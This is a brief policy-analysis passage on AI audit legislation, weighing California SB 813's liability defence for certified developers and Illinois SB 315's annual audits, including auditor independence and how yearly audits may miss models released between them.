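As introduced in 2025, SB 813 also offered certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or damage. The defence would encourage developers to pay for audits, but it makes sense only if certification is hard to get, because it would also reduce the share of the harm they expected to bear and so weaken their reason to want a strict audit.

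Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly requirement gives evaluators steady work and makes it harder for a developer to avoid finding problems by not looking for them. But if the developer still picks and pays the auditor, the problems of company audits before 2002 could easily return. An annual audit is also better suited to checking whether a developer follows its own safety procedures than to checking each new model, because a developer that releases four major models a year could launch most of them between audits.
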